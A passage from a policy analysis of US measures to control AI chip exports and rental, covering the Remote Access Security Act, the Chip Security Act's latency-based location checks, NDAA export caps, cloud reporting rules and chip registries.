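Congress has been considering a firmer legal basis for controlling rental. The Remote Access Security Act passed the House by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but an earlier version had stalled in the Senate, and the new one was still awaiting a Senate vote in late July. *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields, explains that the bill would extend the 2018 export-control law to cover access over a network by a foreign person who is somewhere other than where the chip is. It would therefore reach chips already installed, including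 those in the United States. Negligence would be enough to make a provider liable, even without certain knowledge. The bill leaves BIS to decide in later regulations which chips, countries and users the controls should cover, so the House vote shows broad support for the power but not for any particular limit.

### Location checks and the 2027 defence bill

The Chip Security Act targets chip smuggling. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. It would give the Commerce Secretary a year from enactment to require a security mechanism on every covered chip exported to a foreign country or moved within one. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism, which could be software, a hardware feature or periodic inspections at the buyer's approved site.

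One possible way to check a chip's location is to measure how long it takes to answer a signed message from a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres, because the signal has to travel there and back. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner. However, slow networks can make chips that are where they should be fail the test. The test is also less decisive near a border, since a chip in northern Vietnam and one just inside China may answer in almost the same time.

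Rehman, who notes that she has no legal experience, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so owners may have time to move incriminating equipment. Prosecutors' claim that the Super Micro defendants showed inspectors dummy servers supports her objection. Random visits would help inspectors catch owners whose real chips are missing that day, but inspectors would still have to test that the servers work.

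She also criticises the deadlines. The May 2025 version of the bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days instead of a year. If Nvidia's sales keep doubling every nine months, it would sell about 23 million H100e in the extra six months. About 6 million of these would be outside the United States if the present geographical split holds. Stronger mechanisms could take up to four years, because the department would have two years to assess them and two more to require them. The checks would not cover any of the chips already in China.

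The bill's best chance of passing was through the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported in July on the move to add three export-control measures to it. Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on 3 December to attach three bills, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The main one, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

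The House Armed Services Committee released the final text on 8 December, as Smith (2026) reported in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*. RIA Novosti's *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026) describes two provisions on chips:

- Total shipments of the chips concerned to China and Macau may not exceed half of the volume shipped to customers for use in the United States.
- The Commerce Department must refuse every licence to export the most advanced chips to companies located or registered in countries of concern, which include China, Russia, Belarus, Iran and North Korea.

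RIA Novosti doesn't mention location checks or remote access, so it is unclear whether the final bill includes them. As RIA Novosti words it, the registration provision also might not cover a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, because the subsidiary is registered there, although the November rule requires licences for Malaysia anyway.

The cap resembles the limit in the January 2026 licensing rule, which analysts estimated at 0.9 to 1 million H200s. If Chinese companies could buy up to that limit, they would gain more compute in a year than the median estimate for two years of smuggling. The government's licensing decisions may therefore affect China's total more than any of the counting errors. The cap also depends on an accurate count of American use, because it rises by 50,000 chips for every 100,000 that a buyer wrongly declares for use in the United States and diverts.

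### Cloud reports and chip registries

Licences limit what Chinese firms may rent, but to see what other customers are doing, the government would need regular reports from cloud companies. A rule the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 would have required American providers to verify foreign customers and report those customers' large training runs.

Reports would help most with customers who split their work among several providers, because an agency that receives all the reports can add up the pieces, but only if the reports name the customer's ultimate owner. Reports that include running time and utilisation would also let a regulator check a developer's claim that it stayed below 10²⁶ operations.

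The Chip Security Act would allow but not require the Commerce Department to keep a registry of exported chips, recording each chip's owner and location. Rehman wants the registry to be compulsory, partly because its records could help to verify a later treaty. A registry limited to exports would still omit Google's and Amazon's chips in American data centres, as well as everything that Chinese companies make. A training run at California's threshold needs 43,000 H100e, about 5% of Huawei's expected output for 2026, so an international agreement would need production records from SMIC as well as TSMC.

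Older chips would remain a problem for years. By October 2026, makers had sold chips totaling about 40 million H100e, and no public registry tracks them. As sales grow, these chips will become a smaller share of the world total, but their number will fall only as they wear out. Since the thresholds are fixed numbers of operations, the old chips could support about as many forbidden runs in 2028 as they can now. Closing that gap sooner would require owners to register the chips they already have, and inspectors would need some way to find the owners who don't.
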